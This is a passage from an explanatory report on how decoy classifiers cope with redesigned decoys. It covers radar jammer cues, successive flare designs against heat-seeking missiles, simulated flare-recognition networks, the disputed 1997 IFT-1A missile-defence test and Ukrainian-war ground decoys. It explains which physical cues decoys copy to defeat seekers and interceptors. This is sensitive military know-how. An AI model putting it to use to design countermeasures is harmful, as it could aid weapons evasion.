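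This argument holds for a single stationary jammer, because faster or more precise electronics cannot change when the radar beam reaches it. But several jammers in different places, or one that moves, need not produce echoes tied to a single position. Pu and colleagues describe the cue as a property of a single fixed jammer.

Jammer designers have already added sources to overcome another limit. In *A Review of Synthetic Aperture Radar Jamming Technique*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain that radars that measure height could expose false targets that were convincing only in two dimensions. Researchers then proposed pairs of coordinated jammers that also imitate height. Li, Huang and colleagues expect a general shift from single jammers to cooperating ones.

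The physical cue is therefore still a shortcut cue, since it can vanish while the target remains false. It is probably harder to remove than a workmanship cue, because an opponent must coordinate several transmitters rather than improve one. The two kinds of cue can complement each other. Movement may weaken the cue tied to a fixed position, but it did not stop the detector that looked for coarse electronics. An opponent facing a classifier that used both cues would have to remove both.

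A classifier built around a physical cue can also pick up on flaws in how a decoy was made. Pu and colleagues point out that a jammer's template may come from an image taken at the wrong angle or from a scale model with simplified details. Better templates would remove these flaws. In their experiment, real and false targets came from the same two sources, so the network probably had little opportunity to learn such flaws.

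### The test that is missing

To show that the network is robust to a redesigned source, researchers would need to train it on false vehicles produced by single fixed jammers, then test it on false vehicles produced by several jammers or a moving one, keeping the templates, noise and surroundings the same. They should report missed decoys and mislabelled real targets separately in this cue-swap test.

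Training a second network on the new false vehicles would help show how much of any loss in accuracy came from cues the first network failed to use, as retraining did for the speech detectors.

The existing test set includes unfamiliar vehicle types and viewing angles, but it cannot be used to answer this question because the same kind of jammer produced all the false targets. An easier first step would be to leave one of the four generation methods out of training. This would show whether the network depends on traces of particular methods, though all four still simulate a single fixed jammer.

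### Tests of other detectors

A limited search found no studies that tested how a learned detector of false radar targets performs when the number or movement of jammers changes, though such tests may exist. Several studies come close.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MFE-STN*, designed initial processing steps that fit in front of existing image networks. They simulated data with six classes and kept two out of training. The added steps raised the average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, by 12.19 percent on the known classes and also improved accuracy on the unseen ones. The paper calls the unseen classes "targets", so the test seems to have changed the object that the jammer imitated rather than the jammer.

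Other detectors compare the signals that reach several radar receivers. A real vehicle or aircraft reflects differently in different directions, so widely separated receivers record dissimilar echoes, whereas a single jammer sends them all much the same signal. This is another physical cue that depends on the false signals coming from a single source.

In *Multi-radar collaborative anti-spoofing jamming method based on convolutional neural network*, Zhao, Shen and Miao trained a network on this difference, using simulated data from three or four receivers. With four receivers, it identified nearly all real and false targets once the signal was at least half as strong as the noise. Its performance fell noticeably when phase errors between the receivers made the false echoes less alike. These phase errors came from the radar system, but a jammer redesigned to make its signals less alike could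 have a similar effect.

Two other studies weakened the same cue by making the real echoes more alike. The network in *An anti‐jamming method in multistatic radar system based on convolutional neural network*, by Liu, Gong and colleagues, remained more than 85 percent accurate when the correlation between real echoes reached 0.4. In *Frequency-Agility-Based Neural Network with Variable-Length Processing for Deceptive Jamming Discrimination*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on uncorrelated real echoes and found that its accuracy declined gradually as the correlation rose to 0.5. They also varied the noise and the number of pulses, but not the design of the jammer.

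*Interpretable and Lightweight Dual-Branch Recognition of Compound Radar Jamming* (2026) reports broader tests on the related task of identifying the type of jamming. These experiments included unknown types and shifted signal parameters, so similar tests are practical in simulation.

The closest test with more than one jammer used a fixed rule instead of a trained network. In *Clustering Method to Discriminate Active False Targets in Multistatic Radar System*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note that an earlier method worked only against a single jammer. Their rule groups detections whose signals are similar across receivers, then labels all grouped detections as false and all ungrouped ones as real.

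The simulation included two aircraft and two jammers, and each jammer produced ten false targets. The rule identified more than 98 percent of the real aircraft and misclassified fewer than 0.01 percent of the false targets as real. When the aircraft carried the jammers and were small enough to look the same from every direction, the rule identified only 55 to 60 percent of the real aircraft.

The rule allows for more than one jammer, but it relies on each jammer producing several false targets. If a jammer produced only one, that target would normally stand alone, and the rule would label it real.

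## Heat-seeking missiles and successive designs of flare

A flare is a burning decoy that an aircraft ejects to draw a heat-seeking missile away. Missile engineers and flare makers have been responding to each other since the 1950s, so the public record of redesigned decoys is much longer for heat-seeking missiles than for radar detectors. Public sources describe the cues that real missiles use and how later flares copied them, but give no detection rates. Published accuracy figures exist for networks trained to recognise flares, but they all come from simulated images or from tests whose summaries do not describe the flares.

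### How a missile follows heat

An aircraft's engines and exhaust give off infrared radiation, so a missile can follow the aircraft without sending out a signal that would warn the pilot. The missile tracks this radiation with its seeker, a small telescope and heat sensor in the nose. The American Sidewinder became the first of these missiles used in combat when pilots from Taiwan fired it at Chinese fighters in September 1958.

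Early seekers had a single sensor, which measured how much radiation arrived but not where it came from. Designers solved this by placing a spinning disk in front of the sensor, as White (2012) explains in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, an unclassified US Navy introduction to the subject. In the simplest version, half of the disk is transparent and half is opaque, so the signal rises and falls once per turn. The timing of the rise gives the direction of the heat source from the centre of the view. The seeker then turns its telescope to bring the source back to the centre. Meanwhile, the missile steers to keep its bearing to the source constant, which puts it on a collision course.

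Sunlit clouds can be brighter than an aircraft, so designers divided the transparent half of the disk into narrow spokes. A small source flickers strongly because it passes behind one spoke at a time, while a cloud covers several spokes at once and flickers weakly. The disk was in effect a crude classifier that used apparent size as its cue, and it accepted any small, hot source.

A flare is also small and hot. When a flare and an aircraft are both in view, the seeker follows a point between them that depends on their brightness. If the aircraft has brightness A, the flare has brightness F and the distance between them is d, a simplified formula for the distance of this point from the aircraft is

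d × F / (A + F)

A flare five times as bright as the aircraft pulls the missile's aim point five sixths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare drops back, the aim point moves with it, and the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the missile's view. Once the aircraft is out of view, most missiles cannot search for it again.

The flare has to outshine the aircraft while the two are still close together, so it must brighten quickly. It also has to fit into a small tube, and a small object can outshine a jet engine only if it is much hotter. Quick brightening and high temperature made early flares effective, but also made them different from aircraft in ways a better seeker could measure. Public sources rarely record which missile first used which cue, so the order of the steps below is approximate.

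### Sudden brightening

A flare reaches full brightness almost at once. According to Proietti's online guide to flare design, some seekers reject a source that brightens unrealistically fast. White considers rapid brightening too weak a cue to identify a flare by itself, but missiles can use it to trigger other checks.

Flare makers responded with flares that brighten more slowly, but a slow flare may leave the seeker's view before it is bright enough to attract the missile. White writes that slow flares can work against some missiles, especially at longer range, but are not dependable.

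If a missile uses a weak cue to trigger its stronger checks, those checks never run when a slow flare fails to set off the trigger, even if one of them would have exposed the flare. Detection could then fail because of the order of the checks, without any fault in the checks themselves. White advises that when a flare draws away a missile with such checks, testers should find out whether the checks ever ran and, if not, why.

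### Brightness in two bands

If the timing looks normal, a seeker can still use temperature to tell a flare from an aircraft. Hotter objects give off a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths, so the seeker can compare brightness in a shorter and a longer infrared band. Koch (2010), in *Review of Expendable Infrared Countermeasures*, a report for NATO's munitions safety centre, states that aircraft are several times brighter in the longer of two such bands. A conventional flare has a much higher ratio of shorter-band to longer-band brightness than an aircraft.

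This ratio is useful because it does not depend on the size of the source. In an invented example, an aircraft has a brightness of 1 in the short band and 8 in the long band, while a flare has 40 and 20. The flare is brighter in both bands, so a seeker using only one band would follow the flare. But the ratio of long to short is 8 for the aircraft and 0.5 for the flare. A flare twice as large would be twice as bright in each band, so its ratio would still be 0.5.

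To copy the aircraft's ratio, the flare maker has to lower the flare's temperature, which makes a flare of the same size dimmer. White describes later flares that react with the surrounding air and match an aircraft's spectrum more closely. They are usually dimmer than conventional flares, and their brightness varies with altitude and airspeed. They can protect aircraft that give off relatively little heat, and crews may use them alongside hotter flares.

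A seeker can tell a flare with the right ratio from an aircraft only by the source's motion or appearance. Millar (2018), in *Lifecycle of a Flare Countermeasure*, reports that modern seekers increasingly distinguish flares by spatial as well as spectral differences. Traditional flares protected aircraft for almost 50 years but do not work against these seekers.

### Separation from the aircraft's path

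A conventional flare slows quickly after release and falls away while the aircraft flies on. A seeker can use this difference by measuring how fast the two heat sources move apart.

Flare makers then worked on how flares move. *Airborne Deception*, a trade article in Armada International, lists kinematic flares, which are designed around their movement, among the responses to seekers that could tell flares from aircraft. Millar describes continuing work on flares that closely match both the motion and the radiation of the aircraft they protect.

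The strength of this cue changes as the missile approaches. If the flare and the aircraft separate at speed v across the line of sight, the angle between them, seen from a missile at distance R, grows at a rate of about v/R. That rate is five times as high at 2,000 feet as at 10,000 feet, so a test at one distance is a poor guide to what happens at another. White notes that a flare that fails at 10,000 feet may save the aircraft at 2,000.

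### Size and shape

Even if a flare moves like an aircraft, it may still look different from one. Newer seekers use a grid of sensors to form an image. At close range, the image shows an aircraft's wings, fuselage and hot engines, whereas a conventional flare appears as a bright point with a trail. Seekers can't rely on this difference at long range, because the aircraft is also little more than a point.

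A decoy maker can reduce the difference by spreading the heat over a larger area. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of airborne dynamic dispersion characteristics*, simulated a decoy that combines a point source with one that spreads out after release. They modelled the shape of the spreading part at different times and from different angles, as well as changes in the decoy's brightness, which a seeker might also use as a cue.

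A spreading source has a visible size but not necessarily the outline of an aircraft, so the seeker can still use the details of the outline and how they change between images. In 2012, White expected imaging missiles, first single-band and later multi-band, to become the hardest to defeat, and thought aircraft might need to combine decoys with jammers.

### A missile fitted to American flares

By the 1980s, some missiles carried a processor to separate aircraft from flares. *Freedoms Flying Snake* (Young, 2021), a history of the Sidewinder, describes one in the AIM-9M, an upgrade that the US Air Force and Navy decided on in 1981. Engineers had to choose the rules these processors followed, and they knew their own side's flares best.

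One anecdote suggests that a missile failed against Soviet flares because engineers had designed it to reject American ones. From 1985 to 1987, Jack Manclark oversaw a secret US programme in which American pilots trained against Soviet-built fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg*. According to a remark that circulates online under Manclark's name, the programme received a flare dispenser from a Soviet aircraft downed in Afghanistan and used it in a 1987 test of the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder. The missile reportedly ignored American flares and went for the target, but followed the Soviet flares, which were dirty and inconsistent and differed from American ones in properties such as burn time and intensity.

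If the story is accurate, this is the closest known case to a decoy classifier failing on a new design. The Soviet flares were cruder than the American ones, and nobody had designed them to defeat this missile. They only had to fall outside the rules its engineers had written for American flares. But the story is a recollection rather than a test report, and it does not include the number of trials.

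A similar explanation for a later miss is even less certain. In June 2017, a US Navy fighter fired a newer Sidewinder, the AIM-9X, at a Syrian Su-22 from 1.5 miles away. The Syrian pilot released flares and the missile missed, so the American pilot shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile. Lawrence (2017), in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, repeats a magazine's speculation that engineers had calibrated the missile to American flares, but has no idea how plausible this is.

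### Networks trained on simulated flares

In principle, a trained classifier can combine many cues without an engineer writing a rule for each one. Researchers in China have published several such classifiers for air-to-air missiles.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-interference recognition method of aerial infrared targets*, built a Bayesian network, which stores how probable different combinations of measurements are for aircraft and for flares. It takes 17 measurements of each hot region in an image, such as its area, perimeter and average brightness. In the earlier, static version, the probability of a measurement could depend on another measurement in the same image. The area, for instance, depends on the perimeter. The new version adds a link to the previous image, so the area now also depends on what it was a moment before. For each class C, the network calculates

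score(C) = P(C) × ∏ P(measurement | linked measurements, C)

where P(C) is how common the class is and the product covers all 17 measurements in two successive images. The region receives the label with the higher score.

The training data came from 7,206 simulated missile flights that varied the aircraft's manoeuvre, the missile's angle of approach, and the distance and grouping of the flare releases. The network correctly identified the aircraft 23,937 times in 25,465 test images (94 percent), about three points more than the static version. It also mislabelled flares as aircraft 617 times. The paper's formula counts these false alarms against the score, which lowers it to 91.8 percent if each image contains one aircraft. The paper does not report the number of flares in the images, so the decoy detection rate is unknown.

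The links between images helped mainly where the static version was weak. Across the paper's 32 test conditions, the static version's accuracy ranged from 83 to 98 percent, while the new version's never fell below 91 percent. The static version was more accurate in five conditions.

None of these conditions involved a new kind of flare. All the test flares were point sources, and the paper mentions no other kind in training. The test also used the same altitude, launch distance and manoeuvres as the training simulations, and only angles that appeared in training. Zhang, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the network still performs poorly when the images of an aircraft and a flare merge, and recommend adding such cases to the training data.

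The network's design gives reason to expect trouble with a new flare, because 14 of its 17 measurements describe the size or outline of the hot region. A flare that spread out could change all 14 together, so they offer less protection than 14 independent cues would.

The other reason is how the network estimates probabilities. It counts how often each combination occurred in training, and a combination that never occurred gets a probability of 0. Because the score is a product, a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Suppose a new flare has a combination of area and perimeter that occurred in training for some aircraft but no flares. Unless the software corrects for zeros, the new flare's score for the "flare" class is 0, even if every other measurement is typical of a flare. If its "aircraft" score is above 0, the network labels it an aircraft.

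*Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) describes a convolutional version that learns its image filters from the training data instead of using hand-picked measurements, then passes the results to a Bayesian classifier. The system first scales every hot region to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes absolute size as a cue. The training images are again simulated, with the missile approaching from all sides at 15-degree intervals.

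This system scored 94.17 percent on 24,465 test images, 3.11 percent more than the static Bayesian network. The score includes a penalty for 584 false alarms, so it is not directly comparable with the 94 percent above. The test flares were again all point sources.

The paper reports that when the aircraft manoeuvred at short range, the trailing flares sometimes took on roughly the shape of an aircraft flying straight, and false alarms became frequent. This accidental match hints at the effect of copying the shape cue, but the paper gives no separate accuracy for these images, so it is unclear how far detection fell.

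In *Air Target Recognition Algorithm based on Mixed Depth Features*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2021) added a third label for images in which an aircraft and a flare overlap. They combined features from a convolutional network with measurements of edge directions and reported 92.29 percent accuracy.

In *Dual-IRDet*, the most recent of these studies, Luo, Ruan and Li (2026) returned to the two-band cue. They trained a network on pairs of simulated images, one in the medium-wave infrared and one in the long-wave infrared. Separate branches process the two images, and an attention mechanism then relates features in one band to features anywhere in the other. The network can therefore learn more than a brightness ratio; for example, it can learn which parts of an object are bright in each band. Its average accuracy was 81.8 percent, 3.3 percent higher than that of YOLOv7, a widely used object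 detector. This does not mean it is worse than the Bayesian networks, since the data and probably the scoring were different.

| Study | Method | Reported accuracy | New kind of flare in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Tian and colleagues | Bayesian network over two images | 94% | No, point sources only |
| *Convolutional Feature Inference Network* | Learned filters and Bayesian classifier | 94.17% | No, point sources only |
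| Zhang, Wei and colleagues | Mixed features with a label for overlaps | 92.29% | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Luo and colleagues | Two-band attention network | 81.8% | None mentioned in the abstract |

These accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well the networks would handle a new flare design. As with the simulated radar jammers, a network may have learned only how one simulator draws its decoys.

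*A study on IR target recognition approach*, which describes a related Bayesian system, notes that considering every possible jamming condition is very difficult. A test can be useful without covering them all. Researchers could train a network on point flares and test it on flares that spread out, then repeat the test with flares that match the aircraft's brightness ratio. The first test looks feasible because Zhao and colleagues have already simulated a spreading source.

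### What each copied cue costs the flare maker

A new cue can be worth adding to a seeker even if it works for only ten years before flare makers copy it. White expects every missile and every countermeasure to be defeated eventually, but each improvement in missiles forces a new flare design that is "usually more expensive". What matters is the time and money needed to bring that design into service.

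The requirements for copying these cues also conflict. A flare has to brighten quickly enough to attract the missile, but slowly enough to look like an aircraft. It has to burn hot to be bright enough, but matching the aircraft's spectrum requires a lower temperature. The flare also has to fit into a small tube, so a design that copies one cue well may copy another less well.

Using several kinds of flare together can avoid some of these conflicts. Aircraft crews usually can't tell which type of missile is approaching, so White recommends releasing flares with different characteristics. But the aircraft then has to carry more flares, which adds weight and takes up space. Georgia Tech researchers looked for a single pattern of flares that would work against missiles with different ways of rejecting decoys. They ran thousands of computer simulations, then tested the best patterns using real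 aircraft, real flares, and missile seekers mounted in vans on the ground.

Millar warns that newer flares vary so widely in their ingredients that safety experts cannot assume they age like the old ones or pose the same hazards. The U.S. Army's *Protecting Army aircraft from missiles involves constant battle to counter adversaries* calls one way of developing countermeasures expensive, labour-intensive and too slow for changing threats, and presents a simulation laboratory as part of the response.

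The Soviet war in Afghanistan shows how much a delay can matter. Afghan fighters first used the Soviet-made SA-7b, a shoulder-launched missile that could not reject flares. According to White, flares defeated it easily. The United States began supplying its Stinger missile in 1986, and heavy losses forced Soviet aircraft to fly at night or at high altitude, where their bombing was less accurate. The Soviet Union then sped up its work on flares, but it had already lost many aircraft. White does not separate the effect of flare rejection from the Stinger's other advantages, so the case only partly supports the argument.

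Combat success rates do not settle the matter either. Young reports that the AIM-9M destroyed its target more than 80 percent of the time it was used in the 1991 Gulf War. The older AIM-9L, which lacked the new processor, had also exceeded 80 percent in the Falklands in 1982. The figures do not show how often opposing pilots released flares, and the two wars involved different opponents and circumstances.

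The cost argument also depends on how the seeker combines its cues. If the seeker checks temperature, motion and shape, the flare's maker must copy all three, but copying temperature is enough against a trained network that relies almost entirely on it.

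## The 1997 missile-defence test and its known decoys

The classifier used in a 1997 US missile-defence test depended on knowing its decoys in advance, and this case is better documented than that of the AIM-9P. In the test, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), an infrared sensor flew past a mock nuclear warhead and several decoys above the atmosphere. Afterwards, software from the company TRW identified the warhead by comparing each object's signal with predictions that engineers had supplied.

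The test combined a real sensor, physical decoys and an automatic classifier, which is rare in public sources. It led to a long dispute about how much the result depended on prior knowledge of the decoys. The software was not a neural network and did not learn from examples, so the test is not evidence about shortcut learning.

Most of the public details come from two reports published on the same day in 2002 by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Both are titled *Missile Defense*. One covers the test and its results, and the other covers a former employee's allegations against TRW.

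### How the software chose the warhead

Boeing designed a sensor for a kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. In June 1997, a rocket carried the sensor past ten objects without trying to hit them. The objects were a mock warhead, five balloons, three lightweight replicas of a warhead and the rocket stage that had released the others. The sensor recorded their infrared radiation in two wavelength bands for about 54 seconds.

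TRW ran its software on the ground after the flight. The software reduced each object's signal to a few features, such as brightness, and compared them with reference data, the values expected for each type of object at that point in the flight. TRW had produced the reference data by running 1,000 simulations. The software then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead, and TRW reported that the mock warhead came first.

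An invented example with a single feature shows how such a ranking can go wrong. For each object, the software calculates

distance = |measured brightness − brightness expected of a warhead| / typical spread

and chooses the object with the smallest distance. Suppose a warhead should have a brightness of 10, with a typical spread of 2. If the real warhead measures 11 and a balloon measures 30, their distances are 0.5 and 10, so the choice is easy. Now suppose the warhead turns its narrow end towards the sensor and dims to 5, while the balloon inflates only partly and measures 14. The distances are then 2.5 and 2, and the software chooses the balloon.

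Nobody deliberately copied a cue in this example. As in the AIM-9P story, the objects only had to differ from what the engineers expected.

### One third of the signals

TRW based its claim of success on about one third of the signals the sensor collected. Boeing and TRW first disclosed this in writing in April 1998, more than seven months after they reported the success. Officials told GAO that the contractors had mentioned it orally in August 1997, but nobody could provide a record of those conversations.

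Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight. The sensor had not cooled properly, and changes in its temperature interrupted the signals, which would have made the software drop every object and start again. TRW also left out some signals from the last seconds, for which a government review team and Boeing gave conflicting explanations. The review team said objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the gap started several seconds earlier. Boeing said the signals had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen on a collision course. GAO could not confirm that all the excluded signals were blurred.

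TRW cut the reference data to match the signals it analysed. This follows from the method, although it looks suspicious. The software compares each signal with the value expected at the same moment, so it has nothing to compare with predictions for moments left out of the analysis.

In December 1997, the contractors told officials that just before the objects started to leave the sensor's view, the software had sharply raised the rank of one object, which GAO identifies as a decoy. The warhead still ranked first in the extra seconds that the contractors later published, but they did not publish the whole timeline, so GAO could not tell whether another object would have outranked it.

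The contractors warned that if the same object's rank rose in the first intercept attempt, the software could choose it as the target. To fix this, TRW changed the model that generated the reference data, and with the new data the software chose the warhead. The engineers had already seen the flight data when they made this change, so only another flight could show whether they had improved the software or merely fitted it to this flight.

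The sensor's noisy power supply and high temperature also raised false detections to more than 200 times Boeing's limit. The automatic tracking software was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand.

Even a flawless flight would have been weak evidence, because a flight with one warhead allows only one correct choice. A random pick from ten objects would succeed one time in ten, and being free to choose which seconds of data to analyse makes a lucky result more likely.

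### A lawsuit and two reviews

Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had hired in 1995, helped evaluate a planned addition to the software. In February 1996, she told the company that the addition could not extract the features needed to identify objects, and demanded that TRW inform its customers. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under a law that lets individuals sue over false claims made to the government, and later added the allegation that TRW had misrepresented the results of IFT-1A. She said the company had left out the last signals because the software chose a decoy in that part of the data. TRW had removed the disputed addition before the flight, saying it needed more speed and memory than the kill vehicle's computer had.

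Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the programme office, tested the basic software on 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them. But according to GAO, the simulated decoys were simpler than those in IFT-1A, and Nichols gave the software perfect reference data for every object. This is like testing a trained classifier only on decoys from its training set. Nichols also had the raw signals from the flight but did not run the software on them, citing limited resources.

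An investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office asked for a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a group of scientists from government-funded research centres. In January 1999, the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly. When the scientists rebuilt its critical functions, they got essentially the same results as TRW.

The team also found the software "fragile", because its performance could fall significantly if the reference data did not closely match the objects. The team predicted that the software would succeed in the first intercept test if the objects deployed as expected, but was less confident about objects that deployed differently, as some had in earlier flights.

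The scientists used signals that Boeing and TRW had processed, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's simulations. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Justice Department nevertheless relied mainly on these reviews when it decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. The team's prediction also remained untested, because a rival kill vehicle from Raytheon flew in the intercept tests instead.

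### Postol's objection

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the dispute to the White House in May 2000. In *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, he writes that the programme had expected the warhead to wobble as it spun and so flicker at a regular rate. He examined the frequencies in the signals from nine of the ten objects and found no regular flicker in any of them.

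According to Postol, only the warhead's brightness and the ratio of its brightness in the two bands set it apart from the other objects, and only intermittently, because brightness depends on which way each object is facing. An enemy could change both by giving the warhead a different coating.

Postol also reads the Phase One team's graphs as showing that a medium balloon and a replica ranked above the warhead for about the first five seconds of the analysis. The analysis then restarted with the brightness ratio as a second feature, and the warhead moved to the top. Postol calls the restart arbitrary and compares the procedure to rolling dice and throwing away every result except a pair of ones. The second feature may also have really helped, but the graphs cannot show whether it did, because the time window changed at the same time.

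Postol also accuses the programme of tampering with data to hide a failure. GAO did not confirm this. It found that the contractors had disclosed the main problems to the officials in charge, but had also called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent" without defining either word.

Defense Department officials regarded the test as an experiment to learn whether the sensor worked in space and to collect signals that would reduce the risk in later flights. They had not meant it to show that the sensor met its requirements, and they considered the faults normal for such an early test. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it does not support the claim that the software identified the warhead.

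The technical disagreement is narrower than the accusations suggest. Postol overstates the finding when he concludes that the signals contain no usable information for identifying objects, because brightness can identify an object if the defender knows how bright each object should be. The Phase One team also assumed this knowledge in its prediction, and warned that a defender might not always have it. GAO also consulted Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, who agreed that warheads and decoys probably look different in infrared but cautioned that there might be no way to predict the differences.

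### Fewer cues in space

A classifier has fewer cues for identifying objects in space than for aircraft or tanks. There is almost no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead instead of falling behind like a flare dropped from an aircraft.

The kill vehicle also can't make out shapes early enough to use them. In *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8*, a working paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Wright and Gronlund (2002) estimate that at a distance of 15 kilometres each sensor element covers an area about one metre across, so a warhead appears as only a few dots. At closing speeds of 7 to 12 kilometres a second, the kill vehicle then has one or two seconds left, in which it could move sideways by 50 to 200 metres. In one later test, the objects were about a kilometre apart, which is farther than it could move in that time.

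The only remaining cues are the brightness of each point of light in each band and how it changes over time. Unlike a flare, a decoy in space does not have to outshine the real target, so its maker can copy the target's ratio of brightness between bands without making the decoy too dim to work. Wright and Gronlund explain that the temperature an object reaches in sunlight depends only on its shape and surface coating, both of which the attacker chooses.

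The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) points out that an attacker could also alter the warhead's appearance or hide it inside a balloon among similar empty balloons. Hiding it in a balloon reverses the earlier cases, because the warhead is made to resemble the decoys. If the match were good enough, even a classifier that used every available cue would fail, so the loss of detection would not count as a collapse.

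### One large balloon

The programme office had planned to use the warhead and all eight decoys from IFT-1A in the first two intercept tests. In February 1998, an expert panel led by Larry Welch, a retired general, reported that US programmes had not yet shown they could reliably hit a warhead at all. It recommended that they first prove this against simple targets. The programme manager settled on the warhead and one large balloon.

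According to GAO, Raytheon wanted to keep the full set, partly because a change would mean revising its software, and one senior official objected to a smaller set because the system needed a more complete test. Boeing and TRW preferred to use only the warhead, the large balloon and two small ones. They argued that more objects meant a greater risk that one would look different from what the software was designed to handle. In IFT-1A, a medium balloon had inflated only partly and one replica had moved unexpectedly.

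This was a sensible way to test the collision, but it also removed the decoys that most resembled the warhead, judging by Wright and Gronlund's brightness figures. Those figures come from predicted values for one infrared band in the Phase One team's report.

| Object in IFT-1A | Brightness compared with the warhead | Use in later intercept tests |
|---|---|---|
| Large balloon, 2.2 metres wide | About 6 times | First three tests, then a 1.7-metre version |
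| Final rocket stage | About 3 times | Still present as part of the target missile |
| Two medium balloons | About the same | Absent from the May 2000 test plan |
| Two small balloons, 0.6 metres wide | One third to one half | IFT-8 and IFT-9, both in 2002 |
| Three replicas | Not stated | Absent from the May 2000 test plan |

Postol suspected that the programme had dropped the small balloons because a warhead seen from the front could look like them. The Pentagon's decision to use them in 2002 weakens that suspicion. It is more plausible for the medium balloons, though the contractors also had a practical reason to avoid those, because the balloons were old and had failed to deploy properly in several tests.

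IFT-8, in March 2002, was the first intercept test with more than one decoy. Wright and Gronlund argued that the two additional balloons made the test more complex without making the warhead harder to identify. The large balloon was much brighter than the warhead and the small ones were much dimmer, so a kill vehicle with the right reference data could pick out the warhead by brightness alone. They accepted that such a test might be appropriate so early in the programme.

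An accident had already shown how much the programme relied on such data. In IFT-5, in July 2000, the decoy balloon did not inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, the head of the missile-defence programme, said on camera that this presented "a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The faulty balloon could have provided an unplanned test of a changed decoy, but the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket and never observed it.

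*Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019) describes the decoys used in 18 tests. Two tests, in 2006 and 2007, had no balloons, and in 2008 the balloons failed to deploy. Video from a successful test in 2017 appears to show a single decoy, much dimmer than the warhead. Wright concludes that the programme never reused the decoys that had proved hard to distinguish. Few details about the decoys in the most recent tests are public, so this conclusion is better supported for the early tests.

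### What officials and critics said in 2025

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that grew out of these tests, still uses prior knowledge. Its kill vehicle compares sensor data with stored information about the warhead's expected appearance, according to the American Physical Society. The society's study group considers telling warheads from decoys an unsolved problem. It notes that when tests have included decoys, these have been much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and that engineers have programmed the interceptor in advance to use this difference.

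By the society's count, interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. This rate is weak evidence of how well interceptors can tell decoys from warheads, because many of the failures had other causes, such as a kill vehicle that did not separate from its rocket, and the successes came against objects that were easy to distinguish.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is more positive but describes similar limits. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, in DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025, says the system has demonstrated the ability to defend the United States against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures" if the full sensor network supports it. The report does not define a simple countermeasure. It adds that tests and simulations have included only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures, and that enemy missiles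 are developing faster than the targets and models used to represent them.

DOT&E also wants the programme to use parametric threats, which are simulated threats whose properties testers can vary methodically. Varying one property at a time would amount to a cue-swap test. No public result yet compares how the same kill vehicle performs against familiar and redesigned decoys.

When a classifier cannot tell the objects apart, the alternative is to shoot at all of them. V in the firing rule is enormous when a warhead is aimed at a city, so an interceptor is worth its cost even against an object that is probably a decoy. But the United States has only 44 interceptors, and the American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five at each object they cannot identify. Ten objects, as many as in IFT-1A, would take 40 to 50 interceptors, so a single missile carrying that many could use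 up all 44.

Cost may favour the attacker in the longer term too. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2010 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON found that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defender could not handle at any reasonable additional cost. It added that much remained to be learned about how practical and effective these would be.

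### Proposals from 2026

A defence with interceptors in orbit would still need to identify the warhead. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) argues that putting them there could make this harder, because an interceptor that attacked soon after the missile released its objects would leave the sensors less time to observe them.

Some officials hope that artificial intelligence will help. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite and other data into a current picture of missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the unit said existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects and to keep threat models up to date. IFT-1A could not test the first problem because its objects did not deploy with the necessary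 spacing. The second is a modern version of the reference-data problem.

The request describes only what the Pentagon wants, and a limited search found no published 2026 test of machine learning on real decoys in space. A trained network could combine more features than TRW's software did, but it would need examples of enemy warheads and decoys, which are as hard to obtain as good reference data. The Pentagon also wants the new software to attach a confidence score to each alert, but that score can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar decoy, as in the two-cue example.

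## Inflatable and metal decoys on the ground

Russia and Ukraine have both changed their ground decoys during the war. The public record of these changes is made up of satellite pictures, drone videos, makers' advertisements and officials' statements. It often shows which cue gave a decoy away, and sometimes how a later decoy supplied that cue. It doesn't include measurements of how often a classifier detected the earlier or later decoys.

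### Shadow and texture on airfields

In October 2023, satellite pictures of Belbek airfield in Crimea showed four real MiG-31 interceptors and four more painted on the tarmac. The analyst MT Anderson could tell them apart because the painted ones had no shadows, according to Meduza's *Satellite images of Russian airfield in annexed Crimea show fighter jets painted* (2023).

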